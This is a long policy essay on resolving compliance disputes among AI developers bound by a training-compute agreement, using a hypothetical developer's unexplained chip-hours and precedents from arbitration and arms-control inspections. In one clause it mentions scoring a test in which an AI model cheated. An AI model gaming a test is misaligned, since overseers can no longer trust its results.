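The four developers could let a private tribunal judge the electricity readings. In arbitration, the parties to a contract agree to have one or more people they choose decide a dispute, and to accept the decision, called an award. Arbitrators normally hear the case in private and agree to keep it confidential. They could read Larkfield's whole evidence file, including the parts its rivals may not see, and courts in most countries would help enforce the award.

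Private arbitration would let the rivals help choose who examines the logs, and it would give Larkfield a hearing before people who had not accused it. Neither side would have to rely on the intermediary's opinion of its own work any longer. The developers could also set this up themselves by contract, without legislation.

### Choosing the parties and the arbitrators

Arbitration binds only those who consent to it. Parties usually consent through a sentence or two in their contract that adopt an existing set of rules. WIPO (2021), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes one such set for disputes that often involve technology and trade secrets.

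When WIPO's rules call for a tribunal of three, the claimant nominates one arbitrator, the respondent nominates another, and those two pick a third to preside. Each arbitrator must disclose anything that could raise justifiable doubts about their independence, and a party with such doubts can challenge them. If a party does not nominate anyone, WIPO makes the appointment, so neither party can stall the case by refusing to choose.

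However, the rules assume two sides, while an adverse finding involves the accused developer, the intermediary and the rivals. If only Larkfield and the intermediary take part, WIPO's rules normally bar each from telling the rivals about the award, or even that an arbitration is under way, without the other's consent. Larkfield could win and its rivals would still have only the one-word attestation. If the rivals also take part, the award binds them, but by default each side must send the other a copy of whatever it sends the tribunal, so the rivals would receive Larkfield's logs.

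The agreement should probably make all four developers parties, entitle them to see the award, and limit the evidence they receive. It has to do this at the start, because under WIPO's rules nobody can join a case later unless every party agrees.

### What Larkfield would have to prove

Each party usually has to prove the facts it relies on. The intermediary would have to prove that Larkfield's logs leave 4.3 million chip-hours unexplained, and Larkfield would have to prove that a cooling fault explains them.

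An unexplained gap shows that an undeclared run was possible, but the clause forbids an actual run. If the intermediary must prove the run, Larkfield may win by raising doubt with its late repair tickets. If the agreement instead makes each developer account for its hours, Larkfield has to shrink the gap to 3 million chip-hours, the size above which a run requires notice. The 2,000 chips could supply 48,000 chip-hours a day, so Larkfield would have to prove that they stood idle for 28 of the 90 days. Reliable electricity readings for a single month would be enough. A duty to account for hours therefore seems fair to an honest developer, provided it knows in advance which records to keep.

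Developers might withhold records. Under WIPO's rules, a tribunal can order a party to produce documents or open a site for inspection, and can draw whatever inferences it considers appropriate if the party refuses without good cause. Arbitrators can't seize records by force, but Larkfield would gain little by hiding the meter readings if the tribunal could assume they were damning.

The developers also have to decide how much of the inspectors' work the arbitrators may redo. In a fresh hearing, the arbitrators decide for themselves whether Larkfield complied, using any relevant evidence either side brings. In a review for error, they ask only whether the inspectors could reasonably have reached their finding on the evidence they had. The finding against Larkfield would probably survive a review for error even if it was wrong, because the electricity readings were not yet in the file when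 the inspectors made their decision.

Fresh hearings take longer and expose secrets to more people. They also let a developer keep its best evidence from the inspectors and produce it on appeal. Fresh hearings still seem worthwhile for disputes over fact. A review for error fits better where the agreement leaves a judgment to the inspectors, such as how to score a test in which the model cheated. Arbitrators who rescored every test by their own preferences would only replace one defensible score with another.

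### Emergency orders

A tribunal takes weeks to assemble, and in the meantime the interim restriction may stop Larkfield from starting any large run. WIPO's rules provide for an emergency arbitrator, whom WIPO normally appoints within two days of a request. This arbitrator can order any interim measure and later change or end it. Whoever makes the request must start a full arbitration within 30 days, and the emergency arbitrator cannot sit on the tribunal that hears it unless the parties agree.

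The emergency arbitrator can also require security from the party that wants the order. If Larkfield's rivals asked for the restriction, they might have to deposit money to cover Larkfield's losses in case the finding turned out to be wrong. That would discourage them from using an accusation to hold back a competitor. WIPO's rules set no deadline for the emergency order itself, so the developers would benefit from adding one.

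### Enforcing and challenging an award

A developer that loses may refuse to comply. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to recognise awards made abroad. Aceris Law, an arbitration firm, says that the courts do this without reviewing the merits and that a WIPO award cannot be appealed.

A party resisting enforcement must prove that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that it had no proper notice or could not present its case, that the arbitrators decided matters the parties had not referred to them, that the tribunal or its procedure departed from the agreement, or that the award is not yet binding or a competent court has set it aside. A court can also refuse enforcement on its own initiative if its law does not allow the subject to be arbitrated, or if enforcement would violate public policy. The grounds for setting aside an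 award in the United States are similarly narrow. *The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes* (Stork, 1987) lists fraud, corruption, partiality and arbitrators exceeding their powers.

Neither list includes a mistake of fact. If the arbitrators misread Larkfield's electricity readings, Larkfield would have to accept the result. WIPO's rules let a party ask within 30 days to have clerical or computational errors corrected, which would help if the tribunal had multiplied wrongly but not if it had believed the wrong witness. Developers that find this too harsh could provide for a second panel of arbitrators to hear appeals, though this would add delay.

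Public policy is a particular risk for competitors who promise each other to hold back, because a court might see the promise as a breach of competition law. In *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to decide antitrust claims under an international contract, but left American courts free to look at the antitrust issues again when a party asked them to enforce the award. An award would not bind a government, so California's attorney general could still sue Larkfield over the same conduct.

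Orders to pay money are the easiest for courts to enforce. An award against Larkfield might need little enforcement, because it could release the other three developers from their promises. An award in Larkfield's favour would be harder to enforce, because it would require three rivals to keep restraining themselves, and a court might be reluctant to supervise that. The developers could reduce this problem by paying deposits when they sign, which the tribunal could give to whoever wins.

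### The confidentiality adviser

When evidence is secret, the losing party is likely to claim that it could not present its case. Each side normally tests the other's evidence by reading it, but Larkfield's rivals must not read its logs.

Under WIPO's rules, a party that wants to protect information applies to the tribunal and explains why the information is confidential, without revealing its substance. The tribunal then decides whether the party would be likely to suffer serious harm without special protection. If so, it decides who may see the material and on what conditions, and everyone who sees it must sign a confidentiality undertaking. In exceptional circumstances, the tribunal can pass these decisions to a confidentiality adviser so it never has to see the material.

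The tribunal can also appoint the adviser as an expert. The adviser studies the secret material and reports on the tribunal's specific questions, without disclosing the material to the other party or to the arbitrators. In Larkfield's case, the tribunal might ask whether the hall's power draw stayed as low as that of idle chips for at least 28 days, and whether anyone at Larkfield could have altered the readings. The adviser would answer both questions without stating how many chips Larkfield owns. Both sides could comment on the report and question the adviser at a hearing. The arbitrators would not have to accept the adviser's conclusions, although they would have little evidence to weigh against those conclusions.

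Parties to arbitration have trusted neutral outsiders with more dangerous secrets than those at issue here. The Swiss law firm LALIVE (2024) hosts a collection of confidentiality orders from real cases, which includes the rules for a third-party neutral in an International Chamber of Commerce arbitration involving sensitive military technology.

Using an adviser is fairer to an accused developer than secret evidence usually is to an accused person, because most of the secrets are the developer's own. Larkfield knows what its logs contain and would notice if the adviser misread them. The rivals are worse off because they cannot check the readings for oddities the adviser missed, though they can ask whether the adviser tested the meter.

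If the evidence comes from a Larkfield technician who will speak only anonymously, Larkfield could not question its accuser, and a court might refuse to enforce an award that rested mainly on the technician's word. The developers could lower this risk by agreeing in writing to the adviser's role when they sign, and by ruling out an adverse award based only on anonymous testimony. These steps would not settle whether an adviser can reliably recheck a technical finding.

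### Expert determination

A narrow technical question may not need a full arbitration. It can go instead to expert determination, which WIPO (2022) defines as submitting a technical, scientific or related business issue to one or more experts. Their decision is binding unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The experts usually investigate the matter themselves and need not hold anything like a trial. The procedure is common, and the UK government's *Contract for Prisoner and Non-Prisoner Food Supply*, for example, provides for it alongside mediation.

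An expert would be well suited to settle a dispute over Larkfield's electricity readings. The developers could name a power engineer in the agreement, give that person two weeks with the meter data and accept the answer. The engineer would be a poor choice to decide what OpenAI's framework meant by "in conjunction with", since that is a question of interpretation. Disputes over measurement fall in between, since an expert can apply a scoring rule but should not have to choose one.

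An accused developer might therefore argue that a question is legal to get the slower procedure, or its rivals might argue that the question is technical to avoid that procedure. The agreement could prevent some of this by listing the questions that go to an expert. An expert's decision is also harder to enforce than an arbitral award, because the New York Convention covers only awards. If the loser ignored the expert, the winner would normally have to sue for breach of contract.

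The developers could combine the two procedures. WIPO's arbitration rules let the parties agree that an expert's answer on a specific issue will be conclusive. The engineer would decide whether the chips were running, and the arbitrators would interpret the clause and decide the consequences. The result would still be an arbitral award.

### IBM v. Fujitsu: rivals in a secured facility

Arbitrators have already handled valuable secrets in disputes between direct competitors. In October 1982, IBM accused Fujitsu of copying its mainframe operating system. The companies settled in July 1983, but as Stork recounts, their agreement did not clearly define which IBM material Fujitsu could use. It sent disputes to a group of executives from both companies and, if they failed to agree within 60 days, to binding arbitration. IBM demanded arbitration in July 1985.

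IBM chose as its arbitrator John Jones, a retired railway executive and expert in computer systems, and Fujitsu chose Robert Mnookin, a law professor at Stanford. The arbitrators had only IBM's accusation and Fujitsu's denial, because no inspector had found a breach. The early sessions were like a trial, with six to ten lawyers on each side and 25 to 40 company officers, and made little progress until the companies sent fewer people. Jones and Mnookin subpoenaed many documents but did not analyse each of the hundreds of programs in dispute. In February 1987, the companies gave them the power to impose a licence.

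The arbitrators announced their first decision on 15 September 1987, after 26 months. Fujitsu could study IBM's software in a "secured facility" and would pay for the right. The trade publication Tech Monitor describes how the facility worked once the arbitrators had approved it. IBM delivered manuals and source code to a site in Japan, under an independent administrator, Eisuke Ikuta. Only Fujitsu staff who did no other software development could enter. They could copy onto survey sheets only the information the arbitrators had specified, which covered what IBM's programs did but not how they did it. Once the sheets had passed a check, Fujitsu's programmers could use them without fear of a claim from IBM.

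A second ruling in late November 1988 set how much Fujitsu had to pay IBM. Tech Monitor put the total at $833.2 million, most of which Fujitsu had already paid or received credit for, plus an estimated $25.7 million to $51.3 million for the next year's inspections. The arbitrators kept authority over further disputes until November 2002, and neither company could challenge their rulings in court.

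The check on the survey sheets is most worth copying. An AI developer could let a reviewer into a room with its complete logs if an administrator controlled what information the reviewer took out. The rest of the bargain fits less well, because Fujitsu paid to learn some of IBM's secrets, and Larkfield would not want to sell its rivals the details of its training runs at any price.

The arbitrators also set terms for the companies to work together without deciding program by program whether Fujitsu had copied. Stork observes that arbitrators tend to "split the baby" in difficult cases. Compromise suited two companies that both wanted to keep selling mainframes, but it could wreck a safety agreement. If a tribunal found Larkfield somewhat noncompliant and ordered a modest payment, Larkfield's rivals still wouldn't know whether it had trained an undeclared model. The agreement should require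 the tribunal to answer yes or no on each alleged breach.

Stork doubted that many others would follow IBM and Fujitsu, because most copyright disputes lack the conditions that led the two companies to arbitrate. Her list includes an existing contract, unsettled law, complex technology that changes quickly, and a willingness to compromise. Rival AI developers with a signed agreement would meet most of these conditions, but their willingness to compromise is doubtful.

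### The Bangladesh Accord: two brands without names

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh more closely resembles an agreement among AI developers, because it combined safety commitments with outside inspection. Global clothing brands and trade unions signed it in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Engineers working for the Accord inspected factories and listed the hazards that the owners had to repair.

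In 2016, the union federations IndustriALL and UNI began arbitrations against two brands. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time, and had not agreed terms with the suppliers that made the repairs affordable. The unions made these accusations, although the engineers had found the hazards in the factories. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered the cases (nos. 2016-36 and 2016-37).

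The tribunal did not decide until September 2017, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), whether the unions could bring the claims and how much to keep confidential. It let the claims go ahead. The public could follow the cases through redacted orders, but the brands stayed anonymous, even in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), which leaves the respondent's name blank.

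The tribunal and the parties saw more than the public did, but the evidence was never fully tested. A press release by the Permanent Court of Arbitration records one round of written arguments on the substance, two orders on document production and a hearing planned for March 2018. In November 2017, the parties to the first case suspended it to pursue a settlement. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, about two years after the unions filed them. By then the brands had met all the settlement terms, including more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs, according to The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018).

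A settlement served the unions well because they wanted safe factories and got money to repair them. But Larkfield's rivals would want to know whether it had trained the model, and they might never find out if the intermediary could settle with Larkfield privately. WIPO's rules would let the parties record such a settlement as an award without reasons. The agreement could require any settlement to state whether the developer had complied.

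Anonymity would also protect an AI developer much less than it protected the brands. More than 200 companies had signed the Accord, so a reader could hardly guess which two were in arbitration. With four signatories, an outsider guessing at random would have a one in four chance of being right, and a sudden pause in one company's training would probably reveal which company it was.

### Genesco v. Visa: penalties before a hearing

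An accused company with no tribunal to turn to may have to pay first and argue afterwards, as happened to Genesco, an American shoe and clothing retailer. Orrick's *Court Says Cyber Forensics Covered by Legal Privilege* (2015) recounts that criminals attacked Genesco's computers between 2009 and 2010 and gained access to unencrypted card data on its way to two banks. After a forensic investigation under the card industry's rules, Visa imposed penalties on the ground that Genesco had not met the industry's security standard.

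Visa charged the banks that processed Genesco's card sales. According to *Genesco takes VISA to court over data breach* (Dissent, 2013), the banks paid, took the money from Genesco's accounts and assigned Genesco the right to recover it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, gives the total as $13,298,900. The banks had appealed the first fines, of $5,000 each, but according to eWeek, Genesco claimed that Visa never responded to the appeals.

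Genesco sued in March 2013, becoming the first merchant to take a major card brand to court over such penalties, according to Dark Reading's *Genesco Lawsuit Could Shake PCI Compliance Regime To Its Core* (2013). Genesco argued in part that the hackers would not have obtained card data because its servers rebooted regularly and overwrote the log files that might have contained it, Digital Transactions reports. Visa had warned its banks that every Visa card Genesco processed over nearly a year was compromised. Genesco told the court that there was no forensic evidence for this, according to Out-Law News.

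Visa could use the official investigator's findings, but the court held that legal privilege protected the work of the forensic consultants Genesco's own lawyers had hired. By the spring of 2015, two years into the suit, the court had refused Genesco an early judgment and had not decided whether the company broke the security standard. No public ruling on that question seems to have followed.

A tribunal might not have seen the consultants' work either, since arbitrators generally respect legal privilege, but it could have appointed an expert to examine the servers. It could also have heard Genesco before any money was collected. Larkfield's agreement should give the accused developer its own right to appeal and require any penalty to be held in a neutral account until the appeal ends.

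As far as is publicly known, none of these three disputes produced a ruling on whether the accusation was true. IBM v. Fujitsu is good evidence that arbitrators can guard technical secrets and make rivals pay each other, but it doesn't show that they can decide a disputed technical fact correctly.

### Slowness, scarce arbitrators and secrecy

Arbitration may be too slow for AI. Under WIPO's rules, a case would take about fifteen and a half months if everyone used the full time allowed for appointing three arbitrators and exchanging the main statements, and the tribunal then met its targets of nine months for the proceedings and three for the award. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within eight months, so an award could concern a model that nobody uses any more.

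Defenders of arbitration can reply that the parties set the timetable. Bühring-Uhle (1991), in *The IBM – Fujitsu Arbitration*, considers a first award in just over two years remarkable for a dispute of that size, and Larkfield's dispute concerns only one hall of chips. WIPO (2021) also offers expedited rules, under which a single arbitrator aims to finish within four months of the defence. Parties can move faster still by appointing a neutral before any dispute arises, as *Unpacking the Standing Neutral* explains in detail. Construction companies do this with dispute boards, standing panels that follow a project from the start. According to the ICC (the International Chamber of Commerce), a board's decisions can bind the parties by contract, but only an arbitral award is enforceable at law. Larkfield and its rivals could let a board rule within weeks and go to arbitration only if one of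 them refused to accept the ruling.

A standing panel would also ease the shortage of arbitrators somewhat. Most people who understand large training runs work for AI developers, used to work for them or hope to, and an arbitrator has to be acceptable to four competitors. The developers could look for candidates, complete the security checks and agree which past jobs are disqualifying before a dispute arises.

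They may also need fewer technical arbitrators than they expect. Jones and Mnookin learned about operating systems from a computer science professor's four-day presentation and from each company's seminars. WIPO's rules let the parties provide a joint technical primer. An arbitrator mainly has to weigh evidence and be independent, but the confidentiality adviser has to understand the logs without help from the rivals, so the shortage is most serious for that role.

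The hardest objection to private arbitration concerns its secrecy. A paper from the Supreme Court of New South Wales (1991) quotes an American law journal on the fear that arbitration is a "black hole" for legal rights because it allows no appeal on the merits. If awards were secret, other developers could not learn from them what "material increase in performance" means, and the public might never learn that a company had broken a safety promise. Stork counts the absence of precedent as an advantage for companies in an unsettled area of law, since a defeat cannot hurt them in the next case, but the public may view it less favorably.

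But secrecy is only the default. IBM and Fujitsu authorised their arbitrators to publish an opinion, partly because Fujitsu wanted to reassure its customers, and the Bangladesh tribunal published redacted orders. AI developers could commit, before they know which of them will be accused first, to publish each award's interpretation of the agreement and leave out the facts that reveal secrets. They could also let later tribunals follow earlier awards. The findings of fact would be harder to publish, and a reader who wanted to know whether the 2,000 chips had been idle would still have to trust the people who saw the meter.

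## Challenge inspections and judgment by the members

The developers could also keep the judgment for themselves. The intermediary would report Larkfield's unexplained chip-hours and late repair tickets, and the members of the agreement would then decide whether those facts amount to a violation and how to respond.

In arms control, inspectors usually establish the facts and governments decide how to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone. It reports to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and the Council can impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). After an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, the agency's inspectors established what Iran had done. Governments then spent years deciding how to respond,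 first imposing sanctions and later agreeing to the nuclear deal of 2015.

An intermediary in this role would have less to fear from an angry member because it would issue no verdicts. The decision would also rest with the developers who bear the burden of acting on it.

### Why detection is not enough

In 1961, the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that year in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that detection deters only if the violator fears what follows. A government may cheat, he wrote, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). Iklé had made the same argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*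 (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation.

A small calculation makes the point clearer. Suppose Larkfield gains G from a secret training run if nobody stops it. The inspectors detect the run with probability p, the other members respond to a detected violation with probability q, and a response takes away the gain and costs Larkfield a further L. On average, cheating is a losing bet only if

pq × L > (1 − pq) × G

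If the inspectors catch 90% of violations and the members always respond, a penalty above about 11% of the gain is enough to deter a violation. If the members respond only half the time, the penalty has to exceed about 122% of the gain. Better inspection wouldn't lower that threshold much, because even if the inspectors caught every violation, the penalty would still have to exceed the gain.

Iklé divided military responses into those that restore the situation that existed before the agreement and those that go further. If the others only restore the old situation, L is zero and a cheater risks nothing by trying. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Releasing Larkfield's rivals from their own promises is a weak response of the first kind, because Larkfield would keep any head start it gained from the secret run.

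Iklé expected the injured country to hesitate to go further because it would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. He also doubted that world opinion would help much, since people forget. Roberts, writing forty years later, found that governments had built many new institutions for dealing with violations but still seldom acted on cheating that did not threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach of the nuclear treaty, as did East Asian states in Iraq's.

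The best reason to let the members judge is that somebody else's verdict may not convince them that a violation happened, and they will want to be convinced if they have to make sacrifices to punish it.

### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed procedure for one member to accuse another. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, even if the accused has not declared it as a chemical site. Article IX of the treaty, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sets out both sides' rights, and Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the detailed rules.

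| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Executive Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| Accused state learns which site | At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country |
| Accused state can propose a different perimeter | 24 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
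| Length of the inspection | 84 hours, unless the accused agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the inspectors return to base |
| Draft final report goes to the accused | 20 days after the inspection |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General, who is in charge of the inspectors, and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 states that the members elect. In the request, the accuser must describe the site, name the provision the accused may have broken, and give the information behind its suspicion. The treaty encourages the two states to talk first and gives the accused ten days to answer a question, but the accuser can skip this stage.

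The Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This requires three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The inspection goes ahead if any 11 members do not vote to stop it, so a member that abstains or misses the meeting helps it proceed.

The accusing state draws a perimeter around the site. The accused state can propose a larger one, as long as it contains the whole of the original, and if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the larger perimeter stands. The accused state gains time and spreads the search over a bigger area, but it must still let inspectors inside the original perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. With the 12 hours' notice included, a state that uses every delay has at least five days to prepare.

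Inspectors watch the exits during this time. They can film traffic and check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.

#### Managed access

Once the inspectors are inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The accused must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and seizures, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or let only one inspector into a room. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can let inspectors choose some buildings or rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way, for example by lifting part of a cover.

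Several of these measures would ruin an inspection of a data centre. A chemical plant can switch off its computers and still show inspectors its pipes and tanks, but the inspectors at Larkfield came to examine the computers themselves. Larkfield could also delete its logs in minutes without anyone at the gate noticing, whereas traces of a chemical may stay in the soil for weeks. An agreement among developers would have to require the accused to preserve its records from the moment of notice. It would be safer still if the intermediary held copies all along.

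#### The accuser's observer and the accused's comments

The inspection team may not include nationals of the accuser or the accused. The accuser can send an observer, who may come from a third country. The team has to keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer can make recommendations and contact the accuser throughout the inspection. The observer sees only as much of the site as the accused allows. If the accused refuses to admit the observer, the team records the refusal in its final report.

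The accused state reads the draft final report and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff should adopt the state's proposed changes wherever possible, but they make the final decision. The report contains the facts and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. Every member state gets the report and both sides' views of it. The OPCW keeps the detailed evidence in a protected appendix.

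These rules are stricter than most of the terms that AI evaluators accepted in 2026, because the accused can request redactions but cannot impose them. Larkfield would find the observer harder to accept. It would be unlikely to let a competitor's engineer follow the inspectors, but the treaty's allowance for an observer from a third country suggests that it might accept a neutral engineer chosen by the competitor.

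### How the members reach a verdict

The Council reviews the final report and considers whether the accused broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. A decision of substance takes two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so 14 states can block a decision by voting no or abstaining. Both sides can take part in the review. Article IX bars them from voting on whether to stop the inspection but not on the verdict, so an accused state with a seat on the Council can apparently vote on its own case.

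If the Council finds a problem, it can ask the accused state to correct it by a deadline. If the state does not, its rights under the treaty can be restricted or suspended by the Conference, where every member state has one vote. In grave cases the Council or the Conference takes the matter to the United Nations. An accuser that abused the procedure faces a much milder penalty, as the Council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs of the inspection.

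Syria is the clearest case of members punishing one of their own, although nobody had requested a challenge inspection there. At first the OPCW's mission in Syria could report only whether somebody had used chemical weapons, because it had no mandate to say who was responsible (International Peace Institute, 2017). Governments that wanted to protect Syria could accept such a report and still dispute who was to blame. In June 2018 the member states voted, 82 to 24, to let the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators. In April 2020 the OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and a year later the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights.

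The members thus gave up part of the judgment because facts alone had left too much room for dispute, but they kept the decision about punishment. The suspension came four years after the attacks, and AI developers would replace their models several times in that period.

### What practice inspections showed

Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections many times. In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to discuss these rehearsals and work through a hypothetical case. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records their conclusions.

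Britain had found that inspectors could have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the hosts prepared it carefully. This is encouraging for developers, since Britain ran these trials at government sites where it had to protect national security. The trials also showed that much depends on behaviour. Inspectors grew suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful, and felt that the hosts were leading them. In one exercise the person playing the accuser's observer arrived with a list of secrets to collect. The hosts shut him in a small room for the whole inspection, so he called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

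Other lessons were more practical. At a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a change of shift, when dozens of vehicles left at once and the inspectors could check only the large trucks. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. The experts also noted that the OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing, whom an AI intermediary would need.

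They doubted that managed access was a general answer to secrecy. In the invented case, the accused let inspectors choose five of a laboratory's 15 rooms at random. The inspectors had a one in three chance of finding the evidence if it was in only one room, and about a 92% chance of finding some if it was in five. Random choice therefore works best on buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. It would have the same weakness in a data centre, where checking a random tenth of Larkfield's logged jobs would probably reveal frequent false entries but would miss a single one nine times in ten.

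Protecting secrets in the chemical analysis caused more trouble. The OPCW used software with five levels of secrecy to hide part of the results from its own chemists. At the strictest level, a chemist saw only whether the sample contained one of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and couldn't see whether the match was exact or whether the machine was working properly. A new chemical not on the lists would not show up. Inspectors would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory, but a condition the US Senate attached to the treaty forbids sending samples taken on US territory to laboratories abroad.

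A chemist in this position knows about as much as a rival who receives a one-word attestation. The experts preferred to run the full analysis with the accused watching, protecting the secret by controlling who is in the room. Larkfield's inspectors could do the same with its logs, but that would not help the members who have to vote later from elsewhere.

### Why no state has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by the time of the workshop, five years after the treaty took effect, and none is publicly known to have done so since. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

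The treaty sets no standard of evidence for requesting a challenge inspection, so the decision to request one is political. The accuser risks an inspection of its own sites in return. It may also have to reveal intelligence, and whatever it tells the Council will reach the governments of all 41 members and probably leak.

A challenge inspection would probably achieve too little to justify these risks. The experts thought a state hiding chemical weapons would probably refuse to let inspectors in, because the world would punish refusal less than proof of a violation. If it did let them in, it would already have had days to clean up. At best, the experts expected inspectors to find a "whiff of cordite", meaning a pattern of oddities rather than the weapons themselves. They warned that finding no proof should not count as full compliance, but an accused government would surely announce that it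 did.

Every year without a request also made a future request seem more hostile. The experts would have liked one or two requests a year, so that nobody would treat an inspection as an insult, but could not say who should go first. They thought a request without real grounds might harm the treaty as much as no requests.

The debate returned in 2018, when the United States and its allies bombed Syria on 14 April, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Douma might have been a good first case, since the suspicion was public and serious. But the governments were ready to use missiles without waiting for inspectors, and they evidently saw little use in a procedure under which inspectors could need a week to get inside a building.

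If inspections don't depend on accusations, no AI developer has to be the first to accuse another. The inspectors noticed Larkfield's missing chip-hours at a routine quarterly visit, so no rival had to risk accusing it. If the agreement also let the intermediary pick one member by lot each year for a short-notice inspection, members would have no reason to take such a visit as an insult. They would then need the right to demand an inspection only for tips that cannot wait.

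### An inspection that needs votes in favour

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires a vote to start an inspection, whereas the chemical treaty requires a vote to stop one. Its monitoring network is designed to detect signs of nuclear explosions, and a member that suspects a secret test can ask for inspectors to search the area. The treaty's Executive Council would have 51 members and would decide within 96 hours. An inspection would need at least 30 votes in favor, so 22 members could block it by not voting, while 11 inactive members are enough to let an inspection proceed under the chemical treaty.

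One reason for the difference is that a test ban inspection could cover as much as 1,000 square kilometres and last for months. Another is that seismic data from the network would give the Council evidence to judge before anyone travelled. But the rule also gives an accused state four days to find supporters. Nobody knows how the rule would work in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the treaty is not on track to enter into force.

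For developers, the chemical treaty's rule is the safer one to copy. Abstaining is easy for a company that does not want to quarrel with a supplier or customer, and inspections would deter very little if a few abstentions could prevent them. An unnecessary inspection takes some of the accused developer's time and exposes its secrets to people who have promised to keep them, but it does much less harm than an unnecessary verdict.

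### The 9M729 missile: an accusation without a judge

In the dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the members judged each other without an inspector. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections under it ended in 2001. After that, the two sides could take complaints to the Special Verification Commission, a forum for the treaty's parties. It had no neutral judge, so they were deadlocked when one side made an accusation and the other denied it.

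The United States raised its suspicions with Russia privately in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, without saying which one. Russia answered that the charge was too vague to investigate and made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. American officials did not publicly name the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it broke the treaty.

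In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how the United States thought Russia had got around the treaty. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had tested the 9M729 that way, he said, and had then tested the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

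In January 2019, Russia responded by showing journalists and foreign officers what it said were the missile's container and launcher, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, arguing that inspecting a parked missile does not reveal its range. Larkfield would face the same objection if it invited its rivals to see 2,000 idle chips, since the visit would not show them how the chips had been used in the previous quarter.

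NATO's members had already sided with the United States in December 2018, and the United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and Reuters reported a Ukrainian claim that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If the missile did fly that far, the American accusation was right, but any independent evidence for it came six years after the treaty ended.

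An inspector might not have settled the matter, because the evidence came from past flights. But the Americans evidently knew much more in 2014 than they told the public. A neutral body could have examined their evidence four years before Coats described it, if the United States had trusted that body with its intelligence.

### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies this kind of hesitation. Governments often know about another country's violation and want to expose it, but proving it would reveal how they found out. A satellite photograph shows the other side how good the satellite is, and a recorded call reveals which telephone was tapped.

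Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can keep secrets. A government shares intelligence with the organisation in confidence, the organisation checks the intelligence and acts on it, and the public sees only the result. This is already routine in nuclear inspections. Baker describes how international inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, identify a suspect site and investigate it themselves.

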